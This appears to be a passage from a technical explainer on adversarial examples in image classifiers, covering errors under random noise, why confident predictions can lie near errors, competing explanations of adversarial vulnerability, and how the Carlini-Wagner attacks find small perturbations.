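Ford and colleagues give an example with an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n terms that average σ², so its typical length is σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this is 5.54, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. With only three values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than most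 noisy images.

The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. The table shows it for σ = 0.1.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| one in a million | 0.48 |
| one in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 |

Ford and colleagues point out that even with noise as heavy as σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

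The formula also explains the MNIST result. The average adversarial distortion of 0.058 per pixel is an L2 distance of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6. To cross a flat boundary at that distance, noise with σ = 0.1 would have to move the image 16 standard deviations in one direction, which practically never happens.

### Why random sampling misses nearby errors

In the half-space formula, the noise per pixel is fixed, so larger images get longer perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, fix the length instead. They consider a flat boundary at distance d and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, with r at least d. They prove that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

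½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about one in ten million if the ball is ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, and about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ if it is five times as wide as that distance.

The two results describe the same geometry. Noise must be about 24 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to cause errors 1% of the time on CIFAR-10, and about 167 times as long on a 224 × 224 colour image. Shorter noise causes almost no errors, even when the boundary is close.

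Sutton and colleagues compared the two kinds of perturbation on real networks. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into two-class problems and trained a network on each. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks. Their attack moved each correctly classified image in a straight line along the gradient of the loss until the label changed. On CIFAR-10, the average length of the successful perturbations was between about 0.35 and 1.5, depending on the pair of classes. For each image where the attack worked, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to several times as long. The table counts an image as a random failure if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

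| Test images | Attack succeeds | Random failure, up to 5 times as long | Random failure, up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | 1.4% |

Random perturbations caused errors much less often than the attack, especially on the large ImageNet pictures, but far more often than a flat boundary at the measured distance would allow. With 2,000 random perturbations per image, each ten times as long as the attack's, a flat boundary would allow errors on at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but the observed rate was 40.6%. A likely reason is that an attack along a single straight line overestimates the distance. If the nearest errors were a little over a third closer than the attack found, a flat boundary would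 produce about the observed rate. Carlini, Katz and colleagues found gaps of that size on very small networks, even with a more thorough attack. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

Sutton and colleagues show that the difference between the effects of random and chosen perturbations depends on a margin between the data and the boundary. In their example, each class fills half a ball, with the flat faces of the two halves facing each other. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in each half lie close to the flat face. If the faces touch, a typical point is so close to the boundary that random perturbations of a fixed length keep causing errors, however high the dimension. If a fixed gap separates the faces, the probability that a random perturbation causes an error falls exponentially with the dimension. Random tests can therefore miss nearby errors even when the margin is small.

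### The isoperimetric inequality

Real error sets are not exact half-spaces. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error sets of any shape, but it bounds a different distance. Take noisy copies of x₀ with standard deviation σ, and suppose that the classifier gets a share μ of them wrong, where μ is below ½. Then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The right-hand side is the same as in the half-space formula, and a half-space reaches it exactly.

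The name comes from an old problem about which shape encloses a given area with the shortest boundary. In the plane, the answer is a circle. The version for Gaussian noise, which *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) traces to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974, concerns how fast a set grows when we add every point within a distance t of it. Among all sets that contain the same share of the noisy copies, a half-space grows most slowly. For any error set, therefore,

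share of noisy copies within t of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

The right-hand side reaches ½ when t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies have an error within that distance.

With an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, but the clean image x₀ may be much farther away. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong everywhere beyond. The lengths of the noise vectors cluster tightly around 5.54, so about 1% of the noisy copies would be errors and a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from one, while the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error.

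An earlier paper, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), proved a similar result for an artificial task whose inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere. In that task, the bound applies to the test points themselves because their distribution is known exactly. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so Ford and colleagues applied the inequality to the noise around each photograph instead. Experiments have to determine whether clean images also have errors as close as the formula predicts.

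### Measurements on real networks

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one trained on images with Gaussian noise. They also tested two ImageNet classifiers, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and returns it to the permitted ball whenever it leaves.

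If the boundary were flat, the distance would be 2.33 times this σ for every image. Most of the results were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors further away than predicted. Noise training and adversarial training both increased σ and the distance on average, but noise training had more effect on σ and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

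These results are less precise than the formula. Each point in the comparison is a median over 50 images, which hides differences between images. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, and PGD may have missed closer errors. In one photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 led to the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189. But an untargeted search found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class predicts the distance to that class, but another class may be much closer.

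To test the isoperimetric bound, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD from each copy to look for a nearby error. The median distances to these errors were close to the upper bound for all five networks. Developers would therefore have to reduce the error rate in noise to move errors much further from noisy images, which is difficult. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

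Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, worked in the opposite direction and predicted the error rate in noise from the logits and gradients at the clean image. With two classes, if g is the difference between the logits, a flat boundary gives

share of noisy copies with an unchanged label = Φ(g / (σ‖∇g‖₂))

With more classes, the calculation must avoid counting noise twice when it crosses two boundaries. Han and colleagues compared their predictions with 10,000 noisy samples per image. The predictions were accurate for small σ and became less accurate as σ grew, but they stayed accurate over a wider range of σ for networks more robust to noise. Treating the boundaries as flat is therefore a good approximation close to an image but a poorer one further out.

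A nearly flat boundary could still be far away, so flatness does not explain why errors are so close. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose an explanation based on dimension. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a confidence above 0.9. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. They argue that a set with so many dimensions must come close to every image. Across 18 networks, lower dimension correlated with higher robust accuracy, though this does not establish that it causes robustness. Dimension also cannot be the whole explanation, because in their simplified model a set of full dimension is still about 7 away from a random point, while attacks on ordinary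 CIFAR-10 networks often find errors less than 1 away.

### Are they one phenomenon?

Ford and colleagues describe errors in noise and adversarial examples as "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", and expect progress on one to bring progress on the other. In later tests, adversarial training usually reduced errors in noise, but training on noise did little against adversarial attacks.

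*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison and covers 229 models trained on seven datasets. The table shows three of its CIFAR-10 networks. The noise column covers only images that the network labels correctly without noise, and the last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct in uniform noise up to 0.1 | Robust accuracy |
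|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 96.6% | 46.3% |

The middle row is consistent with the half-space model. In L∞, an attacker can change every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction. If the boundary is flat, this moves the image up to √(3n) times as far towards it as one standard deviation of uniform noise between −ε and ε. For CIFAR-10 that factor is 96, so a network can pass every random test that is practical to run and still fail under attack. The result does show that the shared geometry is of little practical help for stopping attacks by training on noise.

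Other results on noise training vary with the measure. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement in robustness to small perturbations. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found a slight improvement on ImageNet. Sutton and colleagues found almost none on CIFAR-10, but they counted an image as vulnerable if their attack succeeded at any L2 length up to 5, so an increase in the nearest error's distance from 0.5 to 0.7 would not change their count. Robustness to random perturbations can also increase while robustness to attacks decreases. Compared with standard adversarial training, the method in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) made networks more robust to random perturbations but slightly less robust to attacks.

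Noise training can even produce an error region that is clearly not a half-space. With a half-space, less noise always means fewer errors. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a network only on images with noise of σ = 0.05. Its loss was lowest just below that level and rose with either more or less noise. Because noise lengths cluster around σ√n, such training controls the network's behaviour on a thin shell around each image but does not guarantee its behaviour inside the shell. Leaving half of the training images clean largely solved the problem.

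Adversarial training does not always improve accuracy in noise either. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network that was robust to small L∞ changes. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to threshold each pixel to black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat. Ford and colleagues also proposed using noise to check new defences. This would have caught several published defences that merely made gradient attacks fail, because they had not improved accuracy in noise. But the MNIST network would fail the check despite being robust to small changes, and the noise-trained network in the table would pass it with a robust accuracy of 0%.

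The connection is weaker still for corruptions other than noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that the effect of noise on a linear classifier depends on how much the noise varies in the direction of the boundary. Independent pixel noise varies equally in all directions, but fog or a loss of contrast changes an image in a few particular ways. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 76.6% to 44.2%. The 2019 comment attributed a similar fall to fog, but that fall was measured at the most severe loss of contrast.

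The effect of adversarial training on robustness to common corruptions depends on the budget used in training. When Kireev and colleagues used the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.5% from ordinary training. With a budget of 1/255, it rose to 82.7%. Rusak and colleagues found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks did worse than an ordinary one on ImageNet-C. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) concluded that the two are independent, because neither kind of training improved the other kind of robustness. That conclusion is too strong, given the improvement with the smaller budget.

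## Why a confident prediction can lie close to an error

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its prediction, and it does not measure how far an image is from the nearest image that the classifier would get wrong. A prediction can have a confidence of 99% and still change when every pixel value moves by less than 2% of the brightness range.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier sorts CIFAR-10 images into two classes. Its score g(x) = w·x + b is the logit of the first class minus the logit of the second, and each of its 3,072 weights is either 0.1 or −0.1. With two classes, the softmax formula reduces to

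confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|g(x)|))

so an image with a score of 5 gets a confidence of 99.3%.

To lower the score as much as possible within an L∞ budget, we move every pixel value by the same amount t against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.1t, so all 3072 together lower it by 307.2t. The score reaches zero when t is 5/307.2 = 0.0163, or about 4/255. If we choose the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by only 0.1 × 0.0163 × √3072 = 0.09.

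A slightly larger step of 8/255, a common budget, lowers the score from 5 to −4.6, and the classifier then assigns 99.0% confidence to the wrong class.

Multiplying the weights and the bias b by ten changes the confidence but not the boundary, because the score is still zero at the same images.

| Weights | Score | Confidence | L∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.0163 |
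| ±0.1 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.0163 |
| ±1 | 50 | 100%, to 19 decimal places | 0.0163 |

Ordinary training encourages large logits. Once a network labels every training image correctly, it can lower its loss further by scaling up its logits, without changing any predicted label.

### A lower bound on the distance

For any classifier, the logit margin at x is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. Suppose the difference between the correct logit and any other logit changes by at most L per unit of distance. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the logit difference. The label can change only after the margin has fallen to zero, so

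r(x) ≥ (logit margin at x) / L

In the linear example, L is 307.2 for L∞ distances and the bound is exact. Scaling all the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Confidence reflects the margin but not L.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that if a change to the image moves the whole list of logits by an L2 distance D, the label can change only if the margin is at most √2 · D. In the worst case, the top logit falls by some amount a and another rises by a, so the gap between them closes by 2a while the list moves by √2 · a.

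For neural networks, the Lipschitz bound is often far below the true distance to the nearest error. One reason is that L is the steepest slope anywhere, even far from x. If the margin is 5 and the slope stays below 1 within a distance of 4, the nearest error is more than 4 away. But if the slope reaches 100 somewhere else, the bound guarantees a distance of only 0.05.

Another reason is that the Lipschitz constant L is hard to compute for a large network, so researchers often use an upper bound, found by multiplying bounds for the individual layers. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so L is 1, but the product of their bounds is 100. A large Lipschitz bound is therefore not evidence that an error is near.

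### The linearity argument

Trained networks misclassify some inputs that are very close to ones they classify correctly, and researchers disagree about why. Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are too linear. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can change it by εmn. The perturbation is no more visible in a larger image, but its effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. Common network components are designed to behave almost linearly because this makes training easier. One example is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

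To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues treated the network's loss J as linear near the image and took a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

This is the fast gradient sign method. For a two-class linear classifier, it finds the most damaging perturbation in the L∞ ball. If networks were highly non-linear, such a crude step should often fail, but it usually succeeded:

| Classifier | Budget ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
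|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 (rescaled pixels) | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that the hypothesis appeared to be true. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) later proved that a single gradient step also produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. Geometric arguments such as the isoperimetric inequality explain why errors are close, but not why a single step can find them.

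*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. If the argument held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version, but a network can still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions if its slope changes little from one to the next. The success of the single-step attack, and the nearly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues measured, suggest that this is often the case.

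A bigger gap in the argument is that linearity doesn't force errors to lie close to correctly classified images. An unaltered image's score is also a sum over n pixels, so with suitable weights the margin could grow as fast as the largest change in score that small alterations can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out that a deep network with enough hidden units can represent a robust function, but that ordinary training does nothing to select one. The linearity argument explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that leave the margin so small relative to their combined effect.

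### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

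A faint pattern can be very useful for classification but not robust at all. Suppose that images of one class are brighter by 1/255 at certain pixels and darker by 1/255 at the rest, and that images of the other class have the opposite pattern. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides the pattern from view. A classifier that averages all 3,072 values with the right signs reduces the noise to 0.0018, less than half the size of the pattern, and is right 98.5% of the time. An adversary who can change each value by 2/255 can reverse the pattern in every image and lower the accuracy to 1.5%. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including this one.

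Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real adversarial perturbations contain such patterns:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a set of images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images alone and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

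In one version, the target classes were random. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so all the dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated by Crawford and colleagues |
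|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The fixed-target result is more striking, because a network that had learned only the visible content would label every test image wrong. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in ordinary images. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh showed that visible features can contribute a little to the score when the targets are random.

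The theory also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network also reverses them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The architectures that then did better on the ordinary test set were also fooled more often, when trained in the ordinary way, by adversarial examples made for the original network.

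In a separate experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. They altered randomly chosen images until an adversarially trained network's internal features for each one matched its features for a different training image, then gave the altered image that training image's label. Ordinary training on the new images produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at an L∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, however, its robust accuracy was only 2.0%, while direct adversarial training gave 61.6%.

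### Errors specific to one network

Some adversarial examples don't use patterns that predict the label. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing useful. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, test accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

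To measure how common these network-specific errors are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. For each adversarial example, they measured how much the copies' average output changed from the original image, and divided this change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the perturbation affected only the attacked network, and a value near 1 means that it also changed the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would.

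For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful adversarial examples had a value below 0.1 at a budget of 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Network-specific errors are therefore common at small budgets, while attacks with larger budgets mostly exploit features that the copies share. The measure assumes that a perturbation affecting several copies must involve a real pattern in the data, but the copies could also share a flaw from their common architecture.

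Crawford and colleagues also used the measure to study why training on the "robust" images gave so little robustness at 8/255. Most successful attacks at that budget affected the copies too, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features again, which is possible because a training set does not determine which features a network will use to fit it.

### Interference between features

The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues concerns the data, but how a network stores features may also matter. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions in a layer, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and when there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles. Suppose the internal representation h is a sum of feature directions vᵢ of length 1, each multiplied by its strength aᵢ. Reading off feature j gives

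vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The sum on the right is interference, which usually stays small because few features are active in an ordinary image. But if 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, an attacker can add 0.5 to the reading for j by raising each of them by 0.1, without changing j itself.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small linear networks. The input contained evidence for k classes, and the network had to identify the class with the most evidence after squeezing the input into m dimensions. If wⱼ and wₜ are the weights that read off the correct class and the target, and Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, the most effective L2 perturbation points along

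Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wⱼ)

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When m equalled k, so that the features did not have to overlap, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Attacks also transferred more often between networks with similar arrangements of features. They succeeded 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, which left the arrangement largely to chance, and 98% of the time when strong correlations made every network arrange its features in almost the same way.

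The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They tested whether overlaps between the class directions predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, so interference in this layer explains little about the attacks on the more accurate network. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 even without a narrow layer, because it reduced the number of dimensions the network used. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

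Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant less robustness, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a real network. They measured superposition indirectly, by how well a separate model could rebuild the network's activations from a few features at a time. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. This fits the hypothesis but does not show that reducing superposition would make a real network robust.

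If the interference account is right, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. The two accounts are still compatible, because correlations in the data affect how a network arranges its features.

### The bias of gradient descent

Many networks can fit the same training images, and some are more robust than others. Gradient descent, the standard training method, may tend to produce the fragile ones. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proved that an idealised version of gradient descent produces a fragile two-layer network, even though a robust one exists, when the data points are almost at right angles to one another.

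In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) identified what the network learns in a similar setting. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, with each cluster belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other and have length √d. Gradient descent gives every neuron roughly the average of all the cluster centres in one class, although a network could use a separate neuron for each cluster. The resulting network labels clean inputs almost perfectly, but a single perturbation can lower the input's match with every cluster of the correct class and raise its match with every cluster of the wrong one.

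With k = 10 clusters in d = 3,072 dimensions, the boundary of an exactly averaged network is an L2 distance of √(d/k) = 17.5 from each cluster centre. Centres of opposite classes are √(2d) = 78.4 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 39.2 from each. The gap widens roughly in proportion to √k as the number of clusters grows.

The proof assumes that d grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, which is far from realistic, but Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in a simulation with 10 clusters and 3,072 dimensions. They also proved that training with a separate label for each cluster leads to a robust network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on ten classes and then used for a two-class task were more robust than networks trained on only two classes. Coarse labels cannot be the whole explanation, though, because ordinary ImageNet networks are trained with a thousand classes, and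 attacks still succeed on almost every image.

Gradient descent can also favour a robust network but approach it very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost all starting weights the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The result covers only this tiny network, and that large networks are as slow is a conjecture. Smorodinsky and colleagues also cite a proof that idealised gradient descent finds robust networks when the activation function is different and the data is clustered. Whether gradient descent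 favours robust networks therefore depends on the architecture and the data.

### Whether confidence can reveal an attack

If adversarial examples had unusually low confidence, a system could reject them without being robust. Their confidence depends on where the attack's search stops. A minimum-norm attack that stops just past the boundary gives the wrong class barely more probability than the right one. An attack can go further if its budget allows, as in the linear example, where a budget of 8/255 produced a wrong answer with 99.0% confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attacks include a setting for how far the wrong class must lead.

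A network can be more confident in its wrong label for an adversarial example than in its correct label for the original image. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows an image of a Samoyed that a network labelled correctly with 40.1% confidence. After a perturbation with ε = 0.03, the network labelled the image an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures. Under the PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The adversarially trained networks were less confident overall, and their low confidence was a useful sign of error. Against an attack unlike those used in training, however, their confidence was about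 as poor a sign of error as that of the ordinary networks.

Better calibration does not solve the problem. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. This is an average over one test distribution, and attacked images come from another. The usual method of calibration, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by the same number, so it changes the confidence but cannot move the decision boundary. However, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that rescaling the logits exposed false robustness in some extremely over- or underconfident models. Very large logits can make the gradient used by an attack almost zero, which also happened with defensive distillation, an early defence.

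Robust accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence either. At a budget of 0.015, the linear classifier always keeps the correct label for the example image, but an attacker can move its confidence anywhere between 59.7% and 99.99%. *CalCErt* (2026) raises this concern about medical images, where a doctor may act on the confidence as well as the label.

An alternative is to check whether a prediction stays stable under mild changes to the image. Kalita and Singh rotated, blurred and compressed each image, added noise, and changed its brightness and contrast. Their consistency score combines how often the label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed. They measured detection by the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one, where 0.5 is chance. Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, this probability was 0.83 for the consistency score and 0.37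 for confidence. Attacked images thus tended to have higher confidence than clean ones, and rejecting low-confidence images would have tended to remove clean images instead of attacked ones.

Consistency was less useful without an attack. It was worse than confidence at finding ordinary mistakes on clean images in every family of networks tested, and for one family it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

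The advantage under attack may also shrink at larger budgets. In the linear example, an attacked image with a score of −4.6 is almost as stable under random noise as the original with a score of 5. Crawford and colleagues found something similar in a real network. At a budget of 16/255, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, while examples built to fool only one network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

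Attackers can also search for images that are both misclassified and stable. Kalita and Singh found that an attack that penalized instability could evade their detector, but it succeeded much less often than the ordinary attack.

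## How the Carlini-Wagner attacks find small perturbations

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, so a weak attack can make a fragile classifier look robust. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner argued that existing attacks could fool ordinary networks but were not necessarily strong enough to test defences. They designed three stronger attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ distances, that use gradient descent to search for a small perturbation. In a talk on the work, they justified this choice by pointing to how well gradient descent works for training networks.

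### The problem and the earlier attacks

A targeted attack starts from an image x and a chosen wrong label t. It looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ in [0,1]ᵈ

Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem in 2013. The condition on the label makes it hard to solve. Almost every tiny change to the image leaves the label the same, and when the label does change, it switches abruptly. The label therefore has no useful gradient to guide a search towards t.

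Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty, the network's training loss for label t. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to minimise a weighted sum of the penalty and the distance. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), but a neural network's loss is not.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is quick, but its single step seldom finds the smallest perturbation. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced an iterative version that takes many small steps and keeps each pixel value within ε of the original.

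*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced JSMA, an attack designed to change as few pixels as possible. JSMA calculates how strongly each pixel affects each class, changes the pixels that most favour the target class, and repeats. On MNIST, it reached the target class 97% of the time and changed 4% of the pixels on average.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It is fast, but it accepts any wrong label and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

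### A penalty on the logits

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty but based it on the logits. Let the gap be the amount by which the target's logit trails the largest of the others:

gap(x′) = (largest zᵢ(x′) over all i ≠ t) − zₜ(x′)

The gap is positive while the network gives some other label and negative once it gives t. The penalty, or logit-margin loss, is the gap while it is positive and zero after that. The L2 attack minimises

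‖δ‖₂² + c · max(gap(x + δ), 0), with x + δ in [0,1]ᵈ

where the positive constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. Unlike the label, the gap changes gradually with the image, so gradient descent can follow it.

A linear example shows what c does. Suppose that the target trails by 2 and that the gap falls by 4 per unit of L2 distance in the steepest direction. After a move of length s in that direction the gap is 2 − 4s, so the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5 away. The attack minimises

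s² + c · max(2 − 4s, 0)

Before the boundary, this sum has slope 2s − 4c, which is zero at s = 2c. If c is below 0.25, the search therefore stops at length 2c, short of the boundary. If c is 0.25 or more, it stops at the boundary, because the penalty is zero there and moving further only adds distance.

| c | Length at which the search stops | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
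| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 |

A perturbation of length exactly 0.5 makes the two logits equal, which is not yet a misclassification. The published code for the L0 attack, Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016), therefore requires the target's logit to be larger by 0.01.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses that could serve as the penalty. With random targets, the logit-margin loss led to perturbations with an average L2 length of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one that earlier work had mostly suggested for attacks. Attacks using a loss that penalised target probabilities below one half succeeded only 55% of the time.

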